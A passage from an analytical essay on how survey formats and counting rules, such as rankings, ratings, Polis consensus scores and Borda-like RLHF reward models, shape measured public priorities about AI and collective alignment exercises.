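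Other recent polls put different concerns first. *Study Report*, by Travis M. on the website Clearer Thinking, describes a survey in which 403 people in the United States rated 16 concerns about AI. Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* covers priorities for companies that use AI. GZERO Media (2026) reports on a survey in which the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries.

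| Poll | Time and sample | Task and count | Jobs | Human control over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nov.–Dec. 2025, 51,993 Americans | rating, threshold share | 1st of 20 | "going rogue" last of 20 |
| Travis M. | Oct. 2025, 403 people in the US | rating, average | 4th of 16 | ceding control 7th, superintelligence 13th |
| Just Capital | March 2026, 2,012 Americans | best-worst choice | below the top three | "keeping humans in charge" in the top three |
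| Public First | reported June 2026, 15 countries | top concerns | among the most common fears | among the most common fears |

The first two polls are the easiest to compare because both used five-point ratings and people answered them within about two months of each other, so a change in opinion is unlikely to explain much of the difference in results. In the Clearer Thinking survey, misinformation had the highest average, followed by scams and manipulation, authoritarian control and job losses. The counting rule could explain why the two polls have different top concerns, as it does in the invented table, because an average gives more weight to people who are extremely concerned than Anthropic's threshold share does.

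Anthropic also had people flag harms that concerned them personally. In the Clearer Thinking survey, 43 per cent were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4 per cent felt the reverse. A question that sounds personal may therefore favour job loss over misinformation. The Clearer Thinking definition of misinformation also mentioned damage to public trust and democracy, which may have made it sound more serious. Fourth place is uncertain too, because with 403 people the margin of error for the fourth concern overlapped with those of the top three.

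The word "somewhat" also had a different place on the two scales. "Somewhat concerned" was the middle of five options in the Clearer Thinking survey, while Anthropic's survey put "somewhat" directly above "not worried". A person with a slight concern could choose an option below "somewhat" in the first survey, but had to choose between "somewhat" and "not worried" in Anthropic's.

People who rated one concern highly in the Clearer Thinking survey tended to rate the others highly too. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation. Travis M. infers that people have an overall level of concern about AI. The same pattern appeared when parents rated qualities in children, and differences in how people use the scale could again explain part of it. If people had ranked the 16 concerns instead, the average correlation would have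 been about −0.07 regardless of their views, and the single factor could not have appeared.

The survey randomly varied the wording but not the format. About half of the respondents saw a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the others also saw a longer description with examples. The longer text raised average concern by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that extra detail doesn't meaningfully raise concern. The result supports this only weakly, because it is as compatible with an effect of 0.28 as with no effect. The comparison also averages all 16 concerns, so it can't show whether the longer descriptions changed their order.

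Just Capital's poll differs more from the other two. Its three highest priorities were preventing harm, deception and manipulation; keeping humans in charge; and protecting personal data. Using AI for advances in health, education and engineering ranked above concerns about workforce disruption. The best-worst format may have lowered the ranking of workforce disruption, but ratings might have produced a similar result because the list was so different. It mixed benefits with dangers, and almost any of Anthropic's 20 fears could count as "harm, deception and manipulation". A person who finds "going rogue" far-fetched can still support "keeping humans in charge", because the latter describes what companies should do rather than what might happen.

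Just Capital's poll shows what respondents want companies to address first. Just Capital also takes the results as a sign that public support for AI is conditional on companies managing the risks, but best-worst choices can't establish that. Someone who is enthusiastic about AI and someone who wants nothing to do with it could, like Ana and Ben, put the items in the same order. Another question would be needed to measure whether addressing these priorities would win respondents' support.

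In the Public First survey, just over a third of people put the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. GZERO Media doesn't mention how many concerns people could choose or how many were on the list. If people chose three concerns from twenty at random, 15 per cent would choose AI, so a third would be a striking result. If they chose five from fifteen, 33 per cent would choose it by chance, and AI would be an average concern. Asking about the next five years may also have raised AI's share, as asking about the future did for global warming in Yeager and colleagues' experiments. The other options included inflation and war, so the result is evidence of how much people worry about AI compared with other subjects, not of which danger of AI worries them most.

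A select-all question gives another kind of figure. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans to tick every word that described their feelings about advances in AI, and 54 per cent ticked "cautious", 47 per cent "concerned" and 38 per cent "skeptical". The 47 per cent is compatible with Anthropic's 64 per cent for job loss because YouGov asked about AI in general, while Anthropic asked about a particular harm. People who ticked "cautious" may also have seen no need to tick "concerned".

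### Asking the public how AI systems should behave

Some developers go further and use public input to help write the rules for their models. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals in Polis, an online tool for large group discussions. Anthropic then trained a research model on principles drawn from the votes.

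OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise about the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used other answers from the same participants to build criteria for judging AI responses. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) studied what governments, companies and others should do about AI in the news media, rather than how a model should behave. Unlike the other exercises, theirs scored agreement and priority separately.

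| Exercise | Source of the items | Task | Counting rule | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | mostly participants | agree, disagree or pass on each statement | agreement, including across groups with different opinions | one vote per person on each statement |
| OpenAI | prompts chosen by OpenAI, answers written by models | rank four answers | comparison with a model's ranking | no fixed weights; internal review decided |
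| Hitzig and colleagues | ready-made criteria and participants' own | rate each criterion from −10 to 10 | average ratings | more for criteria that more people rated |
| Barnett and colleagues | 40 participants in an earlier survey | rate agreement from 1 to 7 and priority as low, medium or high | average priority | every rating equal |

Agree-or-disagree votes work much like forced-choice questions with an option to pass. Suppose 95 per cent agree that an AI system should be honest and 90 per cent that it should be kind. Both principles would get into the rules, but the votes can't show what people want when an honest answer would be unkind. Vague statements that nearly everyone can accept also have an advantage over specific ones that some people care about deeply. But participants wrote most of the statements themselves, so the organisers did not have to guess every principle that might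 matter to the public.

OpenAI's exercise forced people to choose between answers. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, and each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and explained their choices. Three answers represented different opinions about how best to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by having another model, GPT-5 Thinking, read the Spec and rank the same answers. On average, people agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most often over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

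If the 80 per cent average refers to pairs of answers, it is compatible with little agreement on the difficult comparisons, because some answers may be easy to rank. Four answers make six pairs, and two unrelated rankings would agree on half of them on average. If one answer is plainly the best, and people and the model order the other three at random, they would agree on the three pairs that include the best answer and on half of the other three, for a total of 75 per cent. If one answer is also plainly the worst, agreement rises to about 92 per cent, even though the order of the middle two is random.

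The rankings also did not determine the new rules. OpenAI tried two ways of turning them into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the answers and wrote proposals, and a model judged whether people's written explanations supported them. OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product plans and risks that the exercise could not measure. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It was less likely to adopt proposals that affected the Spec's highest-ranking rules.

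A review of this kind makes sense because participants judged one conversation at a time. OpenAI gives the example of erotica, which people ranked without having to consider children's safety. Similarly, someone might accept a single persuasive political message but object to a system that can send millions. Still, the review makes the public's answers advisory, and nobody asked the participants whether the final wording was what they had meant. OpenAI also concentrated on preferences shared across the group and left disagreements among participants for future research. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, OpenAI said it was still investing in this kind of public feedback.

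### Turning ratings into a score

After ranking the four answers to a prompt, OpenAI's participants rated six criteria for a good answer, such as whether it should present both sides. A score of 10 meant they strongly wanted the model to do something, and −10 meant they strongly wanted it to avoid doing it. They could also write and rate their own criteria, which other participants did not see. After cleaning the data, Hitzig and colleagues had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

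They counted the ratings in two ways. In the full version, an answer earns points for each criterion it meets, equal to

$$\bar{r} \times n^{1/4},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the criterion's average rating and *n* is the number of people who rated it. They then divide the total by the highest score possible for that prompt. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that many people rated, but only slightly. A criterion that 16 people rated at an average of 5 is worth 5 × 2 = 10 points. One that a single participant wrote and rated 10 is worth just as much.

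The core version keeps up to four equally weighted criteria per prompt, chosen because they are highly rated and don't repeat or contradict one another. This removes conflicts between criteria. For an answer about polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion ruled out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another called for relevant Islamic context. But the selection also removes minority views, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives in the group.

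To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new, complete new comparisons based on 140 of the prompts, ranking three answers in each. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time. The researchers also averaged each answer's rank across participants to get a group order, which is the same as the Borda order if everyone ranks all the answers. The full version matched this group order for 75 per cent of pairs and the core version for 76 per cent.

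The two results are consistent. If 70 per cent of people prefer one answer in every pair, and a score picks the majority's choice 75 per cent of the time, it agrees with a randomly chosen individual in 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60 per cent of cases. A score can therefore predict a group's ranking fairly well while often being wrong about individual members' choices.

The full and core versions put about 90 per cent of pairs in the same order, so changing the counting rule made little difference here. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test had only three answers per prompt, and two were rewrites of the third. The full version had also guided one of the rewrites. The two counting rules might have produced more differences in order if the answers had differed in more ways.

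### Agreeing with a measure and giving it priority

Barnett and colleagues first gave 40 Americans an open-ended task. Participants read short stories, written by GPT-4, about harms from AI in the news media. For each story, they named people or organisations that could prevent the harm and said what each should do. After merging similar suggestions and removing those that no policy could carry out, the researchers had 228 proposals covering ten kinds of harm. Another 86 people then rated random selections of the proposals.

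| Who should act | Share of the proposals (%) | Share of places in the top five for each harm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 27 | 10 |
| Technology companies | 26 | 22 |
| News publishers | 21 | 36 |
| Schools | 9 | 18 |

When people had to think of someone to act, they named government most often, but it came fourth among the proposals rated highest priority. Proposals to ban or limit AI were common in the first survey and often ranked near the bottom in the second. Only one suggestion had been that technology companies should get users' consent before training personalised systems on their data, yet this became one of the highest priorities for preventing a loss of control. Counting how often people suggest something would have produced a very different list from asking others to rate it. However, different people answered the two surveys, and the proposals in the first column had already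 been merged, so that column measures the variety of suggestions as well as their popularity.

The separate ratings for agreement and priority helped distinguish proposals people disliked from those they thought could wait. Proposals for local communities, such as annual events about using AI responsibly, had low priority even though people mostly agreed with them. A single question about priority would have made them look unpopular.

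Neither the agreement rating nor the priority rating forced people to choose between proposals. Two thirds of the agreement ratings were 6 or 7 out of 7, and people gave high priority to 48 per cent of the proposals they saw. The ratings are therefore of limited help to a policymaker who has to drop most of the proposals.

Barnett and colleagues describe two proposals as having high priority but divided agreement. The first, that news publishers should limit the use of AI in journalism, had an average priority of 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 3. The second, that employers should not replace human jobs with AI, averaged 2.25, slightly below the 2.28 average for all proposals, so it is a weak example of high priority. Each proposal got only about 16 ratings, so chance alone could produce a gap of around half a point between two proposals.

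It is also unclear what people mean when they call a measure they oppose a "high priority". Barnett and colleagues suggest that people found the discussion important even when they disagreed with the proposal. Alternatively, supporters may have called it a high priority and opponents a low one, which could leave the average fairly high if there were more supporters. The averages can't distinguish these explanations, but comparing each person's answers on support and priority would help.

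### How far the survey findings carry over

None of these polls and exercises randomly assigned some people to rank a list of AI values and others to rate the same list or pick from it. OpenAI's participants all ranked answers and then rated criteria, so they didn't rank and rate the same things. Barnett and colleagues collected both of their ratings from the same people, and the Clearer Thinking test varied only the descriptions. Chen and colleagues also gave everyone the same tasks when they compared stated priorities with rated responses. The idea that a different format would change the values people want in an AI system is therefore an inference from research on other subjects.

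The inference from other subjects to AI values is safest for effects that follow from arithmetic, which is the same for any subject. The fixed total of top-3 shares is one example. The effect of format on how people answer is less certain. Many people have thought less about how a chatbot should answer a question on polygyny than about their rent, and Lau and Kennedy noted that vague attitudes tend to be more sensitive to format than concrete behaviour. That would suggest larger effects for AI values than for many of the subjects in earlier experiments. But OpenAI's participants judged specific answers to specific prompts, which may have been easier than judging abstract principles.

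### Borda counting in preference training

Developers also count preferences when they train a model on people's choices between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, and the developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, which gives every response a score. The developer then trains the AI system to produce responses with high scores. In the usual version, the predicted probability that a person prefers response *a* to response *b* depends only on the gap between their scores:

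$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_a-s_b)}}.$$

Standard preference learning gives each AI response one score for everybody, but people may disagree because of something the data don't record, such as their religion or what they needed the answer for. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information "hidden context" and proves that standard preference learning then combines people's choices by Borda count, although nobody has chosen that rule.

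A simple case shows why. Suppose that people compare every pair equally often. Fitting the model raises a response's score if it wins more comparisons than the model predicts and lowers the score if it wins fewer. The process stops when predicted and actual wins are equal for every response:

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_a-s_b)}} = \sum_{b\neq a}p_{ab},$$

where $p_{ab}$ is the share of people who prefer *a* to *b*. The right-hand side is the response's total of pairwise votes, which is its Borda score, divided by the number of people. The left-hand side is larger for responses with higher fitted scores. The two orders must therefore be the same.

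Suppose A, B, C and D in the earlier example of 100 people are four responses to the same prompt. Their Borda scores were 145, 150, 150 and 155, and the reward model's fitted scores are about −0.05, 0, 0 and 0.05. The model gives its highest score to D, which 40 of the 100 people rank last. It also predicts that about 51 per cent prefer D to C, when only 35 per cent do. No set of four scores could reproduce these choices accurately, because the majority preferences form a cycle. If the data recorded which of the three groups each person belonged to, the model could fit separate scores for each group, with A highest for one, D for another and C for the third.

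Pairwise choices also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. If 60 people slightly prefer one medical answer and the other 40 find it dangerous, that answer wins 60 to 40. A method that added up the benefit and harm to each person could choose the other answer. Hadfield-Menell's paper compares Borda counting with expected utility, which averages a response's value over the people or circumstances that the data don't distinguish. It shows that the two can give very different results.

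Borda's sensitivity to split items also carries over, so a developer who generates several near-copies of a response could unintentionally change the order. The scores also depend on which pairs people compare. They match Borda exactly in the simple case because people compare every pair equally often. If the developer mostly showed people D alongside C, which beats it, D's score would fall.

Real reward models also differ from the simple case because they learn from responses to many prompts and have to generalise to new ones. Borda counting is therefore better at describing the kind of compromise a reward model makes than at predicting the exact score it will give a particular response.

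The paper's remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. A response that everyone finds acceptable might have the same average as one that half of people love and half hate, but the second would have a much wider range. The developer could then avoid responses with a substantial chance of a very low score. In experiments with chatbots, the method detected hidden context and significantly reduced the models' vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. This is evidence that the method makes models safer, but it doesn't establish which rule a developer should use when people's values differ, because someone still has to decide how much a minority's low scores should count.

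The model that ranked answers for OpenAI had also learned from data about human preferences, and OpenAI thinks this probably influenced how the model interpreted the Model Spec. Part of its 80 per cent agreement with the participants may therefore come from other people's preferences in its earlier training data.

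## Differences between groups under different formats

Differences between groups can change with the question format. In KFF's 2012 poll, for example, Republicans seemed preoccupied with the budget deficit in only one of the two formats. Many pollsters accept that a percentage depends on how they ask the question but still trust the differences between groups. If more women than men choose an item in one format, these pollsters expect the same in another. Schuman held a cautious version of this view.

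The form-resistant correlation hypothesis holds that the links among people's values, and between their values and characteristics such as age or education, stay the same whatever method a survey uses. It therefore applies to differences between groups, such as those between younger and older people.

The 1980 experiment on qualities in children seemed to contradict the hypothesis, because ratings and rankings produced different correlations. Krosnick and Alwin suspected that the correlations differed because some raters had avoided difficult choices by scoring every quality as equally desirable. *A Test of the Form-Resistant Correlation Hypothesis* examined this explanation using data from 466 adults in the same survey. When they excluded these raters, the rating results resembled those usually found with rankings. They concluded that ranking may be the better way to measure values.

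The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. Someone who gives everything a 5 has the same score for obedience and curiosity, so removing such people tends to lower the correlation between the two, even if they sincerely valued both. Polls that compare groups also usually include everybody, so the hypothesis is of limited use if it holds only after the analyst removes some respondents. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, reported evidence for the opposite conclusion, that ratings are the more valid measure.

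Rankings and top-k choices also limit group differences in a way that ratings don't. Each group's top-3 shares add up to 300 per cent, so the differences between two groups must add up to zero across all items. If young people choose climate change 12 percentage points more often than older people, they must choose the other items 12 points less often in total, even if they care about those items just as much as older people do. A ranking also shows no difference if one group cares more about everything, as with Ana and Ben, so it would largely miss the differences in strength of feeling that Anthropic found among Americans who disagreed about AI.

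### Countries that use rating scales differently

People in different countries tend to use different parts of a rating scale, whatever the question is about. Researchers call these habits response styles. Some people favour the ends of the scale, some favour the middle, and some tend to agree with whatever they read.

Suppose people in two countries care equally about privacy. In the first country, 30 per cent rate it 5 out of 5 and 40 per cent rate it 4. In the second, half of those who would have chosen 4 choose 5 instead. The share who choose 5 is 30 per cent in the first country and 50 per cent in the second, a gap of 20 points that reflects only how people use the scale. The share who choose 4 or 5 is 70 per cent in both.

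In *Rating versus ranking* (2009), Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues tested two possible remedies with business students in 16 countries. They asked 1,965 undergraduates to rate the importance of 18 job features on a five-point scale between 2001 and 2003, and 1,714 MBA students to rate 29 features on a seven-point scale in 2005 and 2006. The last column below shows how much the differences between countries shrank with the longer scale, measured by a statistic that compares variation between countries with variation within them.

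| Kind of answer | Five points (%) | Seven points (%) | Fall in differences between countries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the scale | 21.2 | 13.2 | 69 |
| Either end | 28.2 | 23.2 | 43 |
| Above the middle | 67.9 | 71.5 | 28 |
| Below the middle | 10.3 | 14.6 | 34 |

(The paper prints 57 per cent for the ends, but its own statistics give 43.)

The longer scale reduced middle answers the most and the tendency to answer positively the least. Part of the change is arithmetic, because answers are spread over more options. If people clicked at random, 40 per cent of answers would fall at the ends of a five-point scale and 29 per cent at the ends of a seven-point scale. Relative to those chance rates, people chose the ends slightly more often on the longer scale, at 81 per cent of the chance rate compared with 71 per cent on the shorter one.

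The other remedy was to have the MBA students rank answers. They read short descriptions of problems at work, such as a superior who makes a technical mistake in front of clients, and ranked the best three of seven solutions. Harzing and colleagues then compared the average answers from 20 countries, using a scale from 0 for the most similar pair of countries to 1 for the least similar.

| Distance from the United States | Ratings | Rankings |
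|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Thailand | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Canada | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Ireland | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| United Kingdom | 0.34 | 0.10 |

America's answers were most similar to Malaysia's in the ratings and to Ireland's in the rankings. Harzing and colleagues think that the ratings grouped countries by response style rather than culture, and that the rankings came closer to the groupings in Globe, an earlier cross-national study of culture.

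This is suggestive evidence for rankings, but the two tasks covered different subjects. Americans may really resemble Malaysians in what they want from a job and the Irish in how they would handle a superior's mistake. The American students also all came from El Paso, on the Mexican border. Globe is an imperfect standard because it relied partly on rating scales and, as Harzing and colleagues acknowledge, was not completely free of response styles.

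Rankings remove some problems because nobody can put every item at the top or in the middle, and there are no scale labels to translate. Harzing and colleagues cite a 1996 study that estimated the strength of such labels. "Good" and "very good" scored 74 and 87 in English, while the equivalent Japanese words scored 91 and 101.

An analyst can instead correct ratings afterwards by measuring each answer relative to that person's average. But this also removes real differences, because a country where people care more about everything will look the same as one where they merely give higher scores.

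Rankings did less to solve a second problem, the effect of the questionnaire's language. Harzing and colleagues randomly gave students a version in English or in their own language. Differences between countries were smaller in English, by 46 per cent for the five-point ratings, 32 per cent for the seven-point ratings and 31 per cent for the rankings. The researchers judged rankings to be more robust because the reduction was statistically significant for only a quarter of the ranked solutions, compared with about 70 per cent of the rated items. But the average reduction for rankings was almost the same as for the seven-point ratings.

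### Differences that carelessness creates or hides

Rankings also don't prevent people from answering at random, and some groups may do so more than others. Suppose that 60 per cent of the people in each of two groups would put an item in their top three of 12 if they answered carefully. The chance share is 25 per cent. If 10 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other answer at random, and the survey shuffles the items, the observed shares are

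$$0.9\times 60+0.1\times 25=56.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6\times 60+0.4\times 25=46.$$

The groups appear to differ by 10.5 points although their preferences are identical. In general, if both groups have a true share *p*, the chance share is *c*, and the rates of random answers are $r_1$ and $r_2$, the false gap is

$$(r_2-r_1)(p-c).$$

The gap reverses for items below the chance share. If the true share is 10 per cent in both groups, the more careful group will show 11.5 per cent and the less careful group 16 per cent. A journalist could conclude that the second group cares less about mainstream concerns and more about unusual ones, when the only difference is that its members answered the survey less carefully.

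Atsusaka and Kim's correction can remove this false gap if the analyst estimates the rate of random answers separately for each group. Using one rate for everyone widens the gap. If the groups are the same size, the overall rate is 25 per cent, and correcting both shares with that rate gives 67 and 53 per cent, a gap of 14 points instead of 10.5.

When groups are equally careless, random answers make real differences between them look smaller. In their survey on identity, Atsusaka and Kim estimated how likely a 40-year-old white man in the Northeast, with some college education and no party allegiance, was to rank gender first, race second, party third and religion fourth. In the raw data, the probability was 0.203 if he was very liberal and 0.046 if he was very conservative, a difference of 0.157. After correcting for random answers, the probabilities were 0.313 and 0.067, a difference of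 0.246.

Most of that increase follows from the assumption that 31.6 per cent of answers were random at every point on the political scale. Dividing 0.157 by the remaining 68.4 per cent gives 0.23. If conservatives and liberals answered at random at different rates, the corrected difference could be wrong.

There is some evidence that mistakes are more common in some groups than in others. Pettigrew and Radley (2023) found that about 4.7 per cent of voters in ranked-choice elections made at least one kind of error on their ballots. Cormack (2024) found that overvotes, one type of error, were more common in areas with lower incomes and less education. Her result concerns areas, so it can't establish that the poorer or less educated voters in them made the mistakes. A marking error also differs from a random ranking. Still, if a pollster discards faulty answers, groups that make more mistakes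 will have less influence on the combined result.

### Combining groups into one list

Even when each group's answers are accurate, the combined list depends on how much each group counts. In the earlier example of 100 people, 40 ranked the concerns A, B, C, D; 35 ranked them D, B, C, A; and 25 ranked them C, D, A, B. The table shows what happens if six people move from the first ranking to the second, or if each ranking counts equally.

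| People with each ranking | Top-1 winner | Top-2 winner | Top-3 winner | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 35, 25 | A | B | C | D |
| 34, 41, 25 | D | B | C | D |
| equal numbers | A, C and D tie | B and D tie | C | C and D tie |

A and D have nearly the same number of supporters, so moving six people from A's group to D's changes the top-1 winner from A to D. B still wins the top-2 count, because it gets 75 votes regardless of how the people who rank it second divide between A and D. C still wins the top-3 count, because nobody ranks it last.

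Pollsters usually correct an unbalanced sample with population weights, multiplying each person's answer by their group's share of the public divided by its share of the sample. If the public divides 40, 35 and 25 percent but the sample divides 34, 41 and 25 percent, each person in the underrepresented group counts as about 1.18 people and each person in the overrepresented group as about 0.85. With these weights, A is again the top-1 winner.

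Population weights give every member of the public the same influence, so a large group can outvote a small one on every question. Giving each group equal weight avoids this, but then a person in a small group counts for more. A stricter rule requires support in every group. The choice of rule can change the winner, as in this invented vote on three statements, where 90 per cent of the public belongs to one group and 10 per cent to another.

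| Statement | Large group agrees (%) | Small group agrees (%) | Population-weighted (%) | Groups weighted equally (%) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 20 | **83** | 55 | 0.18 |
| Q | 56 | 100 | 60 | **78** | 0.56 |
| R | 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 | **0.58** |

The last column follows the rule that Polis uses to find statements with support across groups. As The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains, Polis estimates the probability that a random member of each group would agree with a statement and multiplies the estimates together:

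$$\prod_{g}\frac{\text{agree votes in group } g+1}{\text{all votes in group } g+2}.$$

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in a group has voted. They also reduce the effect of small groups. If all three members of a group vote against a statement, the estimate is 0.2, but if all 300 members of a larger group do, it is about 0.003. Once a group has enough votes, its opposition can keep a statement's score low even if every other group supports the statement unanimously.

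The Computational Democracy Project warns that the score depends heavily on how the software divides people into groups. Suppose one statement has 90 per cent agreement in one group and 30 per cent in another, while a second statement has 60 per cent in both. Multiplying the groups' agreement rates puts the second statement ahead by 0.36 to 0.27. If the software splits the group with 90 per cent agreement into two groups that vote the same way, the first statement leads by 0.243 to 0.216, even though nobody has changed a vote.

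The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* defines the groups as sets of participants who tend to agree with one another, so they are not demographic groups. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee support among women, older people or a religious minority. If the minority's members are spread across the opinion groups, they could all reject a statement that still scores well in every group.

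### Group differences in feedback on AI

Tests with AI systems have looked more closely at whose answers count than at question format. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains feedback from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, which Chen and colleagues later analysed. The 21 models tested are now old, but the study shows how changing the sample can change the result.

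Kirk and colleagues turned people's scores into contests between pairs of models and ranked the models by their wins. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa, and Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Comparing pairs removes most of the effect of generous or harsh scoring, so response styles are unlikely to explain these shifts. Chance could explain some of them, because the order of the top ten models varied considerably when the researchers drew random samples of 100 people from all participants.

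They also simulated different panels of Americans choosing one model for everybody. Each panel picked the model it had rated highest on average, and the researchers checked how well that model suited other people. Larger panels generally chose better. Panels of 100 men chose models that suited the population as a whole less well than those chosen by panels of 100 people drawn from the full sample. Panels of 100 white people chose better than representative panels for the population as a whole, but worse for people who weren't white.

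No model satisfied a majority. Participants chose the most popular one 45 per cent of the time when they saw it beside other models, usually three. Chance alone would give about 25 per cent.

These simulations test the effect of sampling but not of format, because everyone scored the responses on the same slider. Kirk and colleagues concede that such scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are. On the separate questions about importance, the high average scores for factuality, fluency and helpfulness also left little room for one group to score higher than another.

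*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared countries more systematically. YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose one of four responses to each. For most requests, three responses differed on one of two scales derived from the World Values Survey, and the fourth was an ordinary response from Meta's Llama model. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy.

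People within each country differed widely, but the two scales accounted for little of the difference between countries. Nearly everyone answered in a local language, so English questionnaires can't have caused the similarity, as they did for Harzing and colleagues. But part of the variation within countries may be chance, because each person probably saw about seven requests for each scale. Someone who chose at random among the three responses, scored 0, 0.5 and 1, would typically score about 0.15 from the middle of the scale. Random choices would also make countries look more alike.

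The list of options can hide differences between groups. If someone writes to a chatbot about a bereavement, religious people may prefer an answer that mentions faith. When all four responses are secular, they can't express that preference, and they may appear to want the same thing as secular people. This problem arose with ordinary model responses. When Zhang and colleagues had models produce four responses independently, on average only 15 per cent of the sets contained one that favoured traditional values. The figure rose to 60 per cent when they asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values.

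They then trained models on both kinds of response sets. Training on the independently written responses hardly moved the models towards the chosen values. With the more varied responses, the fine-tuned models beat the originals in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. This directly tests how the available responses affect what a model can learn, but a language model rather than people chose the preferred responses and judged the results.

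Zhang and colleagues used the more varied responses to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. It includes subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers can therefore apply different weights and counting rules to the same answers. But when only ten people judge a prompt, each person accounts for 10 percentage points, so comparing groups will usually require combining many prompts.

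Not every study finds large differences between groups. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people judged which of two actions was preferable in each of a series of situations, and a neutral answer counted as half a vote for each action. Different demographic groups chose actions that showed particular traits at similar rates. Because these rates combine many situations, two groups could have the same average and still disagree about individual cases. The study recommends larger and more culturally varied samples.

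*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) is the most direct work on format. It compares separate models trained on ratings from different demographic groups, on versions of the ratings with five, three or two categories, and on data produced by five ways of handling disagreement. If three people rate a response 5, 5 and 1, a majority vote gives 5 and a rounded average gives 4. Using only the first person's rating could give 5 or 1, and keeping all the ratings preserves the disagreement. Requiring full agreement removes the response from the data, along with every other response on which groups disagree.

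Those experiments vary how developers process ratings, but they don't compare people who rate AI values with people who rank them. That switching between rating and ranking would change group differences is therefore still only inferred from surveys of American adults and business students. The effect of response styles on international surveys about AI is also an inference. If one group answers carelessly more often than another, that can create false gaps between them. The size of these gaps depends on how often each group answers at random, which none of these AI studies measured with an anchor question.
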